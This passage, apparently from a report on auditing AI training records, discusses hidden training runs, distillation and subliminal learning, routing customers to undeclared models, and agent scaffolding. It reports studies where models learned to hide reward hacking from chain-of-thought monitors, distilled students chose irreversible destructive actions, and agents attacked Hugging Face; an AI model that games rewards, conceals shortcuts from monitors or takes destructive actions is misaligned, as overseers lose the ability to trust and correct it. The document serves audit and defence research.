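| Run S was supervised fine-tuning | Who described it that way | The code, the data and where the data came from |
| No other run contributed to M | Who made the promise | What else the developer's computers were doing |
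| M answered this request | Which server made the claim | Whether that server could sign for another model |

### Runs that the record omits

A hash chain can prove what it contains, but it can't prove that no other training runs existed. A developer can also rebuild a private chain to leave out a run. To rule out a hidden run, an auditor has to look for the resources it would have used.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and a verifier checks the entries, partly by repeating some of the jobs. The data centre then tries to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

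Accounting for chip time works better for ruling out large runs than small ones. Suppose the developer has 1,000 chips for 90 days, or 2.16 million chip-hours, and run R needs 40,000. To rule R out, the register would have to account for more than 98% of those chip-hours. Idle time alone could make that impossible. Meta's OPT-175B job was running less than 60% of the time, and an auditor would need good evidence that the chips were idle for the rest.

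Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the total from power meters and other sensors outside the chips, but they list converting power to computation as an open problem. Reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty because most of the computation goes into generating the model's attempts, which looks much like serving customers. Scher and Thiergart also consider limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that text can pass between groups but the much larger gradients can't. This would obstruct run P far more than run R, because R's attempts are text and, for a small enough model, the updates could happen inside one group.

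Baker and colleagues consider uses of thousands of chips over several months. Many reinforcement learning runs are shorter than that, and the one for the largest K2-Horizon model took 4.7 days. The developer could also rent chips elsewhere, so the accounting has to cover computers that the auditor doesn't know about. Whistleblower programmes don't need new technology, but their success depends on how many people knew about the run and how loyal they are, so a small team could keep it secret.

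It is better to control the use of hidden models than to try to prove that none exist. Baker and colleagues want verifiers to confirm that both a model and its outputs were produced as the developer claims. This amounts to requiring a declared history for every model served at scale. The developer could still carry out R in secret, but it couldn't sell R50 to millions of people without declaring it or passing off its answers as another model's.

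This reply does not cover small services, and an invoice tool for one company may be very small. The buyer can fix that by writing the same requirement into the contract, whatever the scale. The reply also leaves the developer free to use R50 internally, including to write training data for M. The technical checks are not ready either. Baker and colleagues expect developers to be able to get around both the on-chip and off-chip methods until research has advanced substantially.

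### Agentic behaviour that arrives through data

Suppose the developer trained an undeclared agentic model from P1000 and used it to write the worked examples for run S. This is distillation, so S20 would have no weight link to that model, and every replay of run S would still succeed.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a model was trained on another model's outputs, as the cases of Rio 3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron models show. Comparing weights can't test the claim that Rio was distilled from a stronger model, because distillation doesn't copy the teacher's weights into the student. Comparing behaviour showed that some Nemotron models resembled Qwen, but it didn't show whether training data written by Qwen caused the resemblance.

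Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether cleaning the data would help. Their main experiment went as follows:

1. They trained a teacher on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right answer, such as removing a spam account.
2. The teacher wrote 400 examples of safe tasks, such as reading files and generating reports.
3. A filter discarded every example that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, such as "delet", "purg" and "wipe".
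4. They trained a fresh copy of the same Llama model on what remained.
5. They gave this student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could choose between destructive and reversible actions.

The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The student's rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs. Some of the increase may come from learning the format of the examples, so Dang and colleagues also trained a control model on examples from a teacher that used reversible actions. When agents could investigate before acting, only the effect of the teacher's bias remained.

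An AI auditor that read the examples one at a time didn't prevent the transfer either. However, the number of examples that passed the filter was a strong clue. The filter kept only 64, 127 and 245 of the 400 examples in three runs with the biased teacher, but at least 397 with the control teachers. A lineage record should therefore include hashes of the unfiltered data, the filter and the examples it kept.

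### Subliminal learning

Traits can pass through data with even less connection to them. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a student model picks up a teacher model's preference, such as a favourite animal, from training on lists of numbers the teacher generated. They attributed the effect to the two models starting from the same weights. A simplified version of their argument needs only one step of training.

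Let the student have weights θ₀ and the teacher have θ₀ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its preference. Let *g* be the gradient of the model's output on some piece of text. The two outputs then differ by about *g*·δ, and a step that makes the student's output more like the teacher's changes the student's weights by

Δ = η(g·δ)g,  so  Δ·δ = η(g·δ)² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher along δ, whatever the text is about. If the student starts from different weights, its gradient isn't *g*, and the result can have either sign.

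This would suggest that unrelated models are safe from the effect. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that they aren't entirely. They trained many students on number lists with different settings and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every control student:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
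|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Sharing initial weights therefore makes the effect much stronger in these models, but the effect can occur without it. That matters for the lineage example because the undeclared teacher and run S both start from P1000. The medians leave out students that showed no clear gain, so they overstate the average effect.

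Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect disappeared when training changed all the weights instead of the small added set that LoRA trains, and that it depended heavily on details such as the system prompt. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect by training all the weights of a model with 160 million of them, so LoRA isn't necessary, but the effect may still be fragile in larger models. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports transfer in models that also process images, though its strength varied with the preference, the model and the method of generating the numbers.

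Most of these experiments concern simple preferences, such as a taste for pandas, which are very different from the ability to carry out a task with hundreds of actions. A model is more likely to acquire that ability through ordinary distillation from an agent's transcripts. Subliminal learning is mainly a reason not to clear a dataset just because its contents look harmless. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a dataset of concise answers passed biases between model families, and none of the defences they tried could reliably detect the biases.

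Tang and colleagues also used a form of distillation that would leave no teacher-written text in the dataset. The student reads the start of a public document and writes its own continuation. The teacher then gives a probability for every possible next word at each point, and the student learns to match those probabilities. The data field of a lineage entry would cover only public text and the student's words. The teacher's probabilities are used to compute the loss, so the record has to include the teacher's hash among the inputs to the training code.

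The best way to trace generated training data is to extend the lineage graph to the teacher models that produced it. Each generated example would carry the hash of its teacher model, and an auditor would search that model's history too. If the developer kept the prompts and random seeds, the auditor could regenerate a sample of the examples with the declared model and check whether the text matches. A mismatch would expose a false declaration, provided the software is deterministic.

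A lineage record wouldn't show who wrote the text taken from the web, where AI agents now write a good deal. A strict ban on any influence from AI agents would probably rule out every recent model, so a contract has to say how much generated data counts and from what kind of source. Checking only for reinforcement learning would be a mistake. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an informal research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from later reinforcement learning.

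### Settings that don't do what their names suggest

A hash of a configuration file can show that the file hasn't changed, but not what its settings mean. For instance, a setting that weights each example in the loss has the same name in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where every weight is 1, and in reinforcement learning, where the weights are scores for the model's own attempts.

A setting can also have an effect that its name doesn't suggest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Google wanted to estimate how the pressure affected reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts to earn its reward instead of doing the task properly.

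Words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a similar run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on its reasoning probably caused the change.

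The run didn't contribute to any production model. If Google had recorded it in a hash chain, every entry could have been accurate, and a successful replay still would not have shown that the model had learned not to mention its shortcuts.

Anthropic accidentally created a similar problem in models it released. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* describes an error that exposed the model's reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed. It was limited to computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and maths tasks. Commenters disagree about how much it changed the models. One argues that the reward for such tasks depends only on whether the model finished them, while another replies that a grader could easily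 penalise a stated plan to cheat.

The post suggests two checks that an outside auditor could also use. The first is to read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function received. If 8% of all such inputs contain reasoning that shouldn't be there, the chance of seeing none in those 100 is about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have less than a 1% chance of finding an earlier error that affected less than 0.01% of samples. The second check is to change only the reasoning in a recorded attempt, recalculate the reward and see whether it differs. A computer can do this for thousands of attempts.

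Both checks need the inputs to the reward, so a record of run R should include their hashes, and the developer should keep the files. The checks also find only mistakes that somebody has thought to look for. An auditor who tests whether the reward depends on the reasoning won't learn that it also depends on, for example, how many tools the model used.

### When customers get a different model

Even if M's history is flawless, customers may learn nothing from it about the model they use. A company that offers M through an online service could answer some requests with R50. It could also train a LoRA adapter, which is a small file, in run R and load it on top of M. M's own files would still have the right hashes.

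Companies update their services often, so the model in use often differs from the one that was approved, without any intent to deceive. Koch proposes checking the approval again immediately before a release, against the exact file being released. Kainan and Hershman's log format has separate fields for the model a user requested and the model that answered, but the second field is optional, and whoever fills it in has to know which model answered.

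Attested serving would be stronger. The service would run M inside protected hardware that hashes the weights and code and signs the hash. Scher and Thiergart propose this to show that the model in an evaluation is the same as the one in training or deployment. The hash has to cover any adapter, the system prompt and the software that chooses between models, or the company could change M's behaviour without changing the hash. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand a government determined to break them.

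An auditor who has M's weights can also rerun a random sample of real requests on M and compare the answers. If the service sends 5% of its requests to another model, a sample of 60 would miss this about 5% of the time. The sample has to come from ordinary traffic, because a company could recognise test questions and send them all to M. Rounding can change an answer even when it comes from M, so the auditor would need the random seeds and a tolerance, as with replays of training.

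Neither method covers a copy of the model running somewhere else. To monitor every copy, Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. This can't work for a model that anyone can download.

### Tools and prompts added after release

The weakest part of the developer's argument is the step from M's training to what M can do. Anyone with access to M can turn it into an agent with a short program:

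1. The program gives M a goal and a list of tools.
2. M writes a command.
3. The program runs the command and adds the result to M's next prompt.
4. It repeats this until M writes that the task is finished.

None of this changes a weight, so M keeps its hash and its history. A model without agentic training will probably lose track of long tasks more often, so the training history is useful evidence. But a general-purpose model can do some damage without any special training. In one of Dang and colleagues' tests, where the tools actually changed the simulated files and accounts, the original Llama model, before any of their training, irreversibly destroyed something in 6.4% of episodes.

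Conversely, R50 has an agentic history but can't delete a file if the software around it accepts only one text answer and offers no tools. Kainan and Hershman make this point about the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The agents' isolation, tool access and task limits were all part of the surrounding software, not the weights.

Behavioural tests are the obvious way to address this limit, since they measure what M does rather than how it was made. The auditor should give M good tools and a well-written prompt, because a test without them would underestimate it. The results still depend heavily on the set-up. In Dang and colleagues' first evaluation, which used 20 tasks, a bias seemed to pass more easily in one direction between a small and a large model. With 100 tasks, the difference almost disappeared. In another test, on realistic command-line tasks, a bias towards unsafe file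 permissions appeared in only 7.7% of cases. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is at an early stage. A test can show that M can act as an agent, but M may fail only because the tester used the wrong prompt.

Someone also has to monitor how the model is used after testing. Kainan and Hershman's scheme would record the model, tools and actions in each session, then sign the logs together with the result. An auditor could see from these logs, for example, that an invoice tool had started sending emails. The scheme is still a design with no results from real use, and it can't reveal a session that nobody logged.

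A contract therefore needs to specify whether it forbids agentic training, agentic ability or agentic use. Lineage records mainly help check a ban on training. A buyer worried about an invoice tool acting on its own would get more protection from using software the buyer controls to block the tool's access to email, payments and the command line.
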